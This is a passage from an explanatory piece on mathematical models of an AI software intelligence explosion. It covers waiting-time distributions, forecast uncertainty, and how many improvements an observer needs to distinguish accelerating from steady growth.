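| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Unusually short and long waits average out over hundreds of small improvements. If progress instead comes from a few large ones, the total time depends mostly on the first one or two waits, because later ones are much shorter, and a slow first breakthrough can add years to it.

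In this model, a forecaster's uncertainty about the date shrinks only in proportion to the time left. After each improvement the same process repeats at a faster rate, so the remaining time has the same distribution on a shorter scale. For improvements that double efficiency, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and 90% of outcomes lie between 2.1 and 7.1 times that doubling time. Li and colleagues calculate that if a response takes twelve months and must be ready in time with 95% probability, it has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In their example the expected doubling time is 4.5 months at the outset, so even a response begun then would be too late to meet the 95% requirement.

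All of this assumes that the exponents are known. If they are not, the uncertainty is much larger. Li and colleagues convert Ho and Whitfill's 90% range for r in computer vision into a probability distribution, which gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, even though each possible wait is finite, because values of r just above 1 give extremely long waits and are common enough in the distribution. Li and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration, not as a forecast for AI.

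### How many improvements an observer must see

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could tell such an explosion from steady growth. The observer records the waiting time before each improvement, then decides once whether improvements arrive at a constant average rate or each one raises the rate by a known factor. Whichever is true, the observer can be wrong at most 5% of the time.

If each improvement is 10% and λ − β = 0.39, each one raises the rate at which improvements arrive by a factor of 1.1^0.39, or 1.038. At the start, an improvement arrives every 19 days on average. The waits vary randomly by far more than 3.8%, so the change from one to the next can't be seen, but the changes add up. Thirty improvements would take an average of 18.6 months under steady growth, with a typical variation of 3.4 months either way, and 11.4 months under accelerating growth. Thirty is the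 smallest number that keeps both the chance of mistaking steady growth for accelerating growth and the chance of the reverse below 5%.

For small improvements, the number needed is approximately

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3),

where ℓ is the natural logarithm of the factor by which each improvement raises the rate. Here ℓ is 0.037, and the formula gives 28.6, close to the exact answer of 30. The power of two-thirds comes from the way evidence accumulates. After k improvements the logarithm of the rate has shifted by kℓ, and the evidence from the next wait is proportional to the square of that shift. Adding up the squares over n waits gives a total proportional to ℓ²n³, which has to reach a fixed level. If each improvement has a tenth of the effect, the observer therefore needs only about 4.6 times as many.

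| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until then | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days |

In the worked case, by the time the observer can decide, software is already 17 times as efficient and improvements arrive about every six days. If progress comes in doublings, the observer can decide only when progress is about ten times as fast as at the start. Observers get much more warning of an explosion made of many small steps than of one made of a few breakthroughs.

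Real observers would need more evidence than this, because Li and colleagues made the test as favourable as they could. Their observer sees every improvement and knows both the original rate and how strong the acceleration would be. An observer who did not know the original rate would probably need about 60% more improvements. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements would be enough.

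Improvements are difficult to count. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped them into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. An observer could count 722, 719 or 372 ideas and still not know how many help to build better AI.

A successful test would also establish less than it seems to, since it compares only two laws that continue forever. Ord points out that growth over a finite period cannot alone confirm or rule out a singularity. World population illustrates why it cannot confirm one. The data up to 1960 clearly favoured accelerating growth over a steady exponential, and that conclusion was correct for the two thousand years they covered.

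In Moravec's weakest exponential law, by contrast, knowledge W grows at the rate exp(W^¼) and reaches infinity after 24 units of time. For the first 13.6 units, until W reaches 256, a 1% increase in knowledge speeds up progress by less than 1%, so an observer would measure only diminishing returns and find no sign of the singularity.
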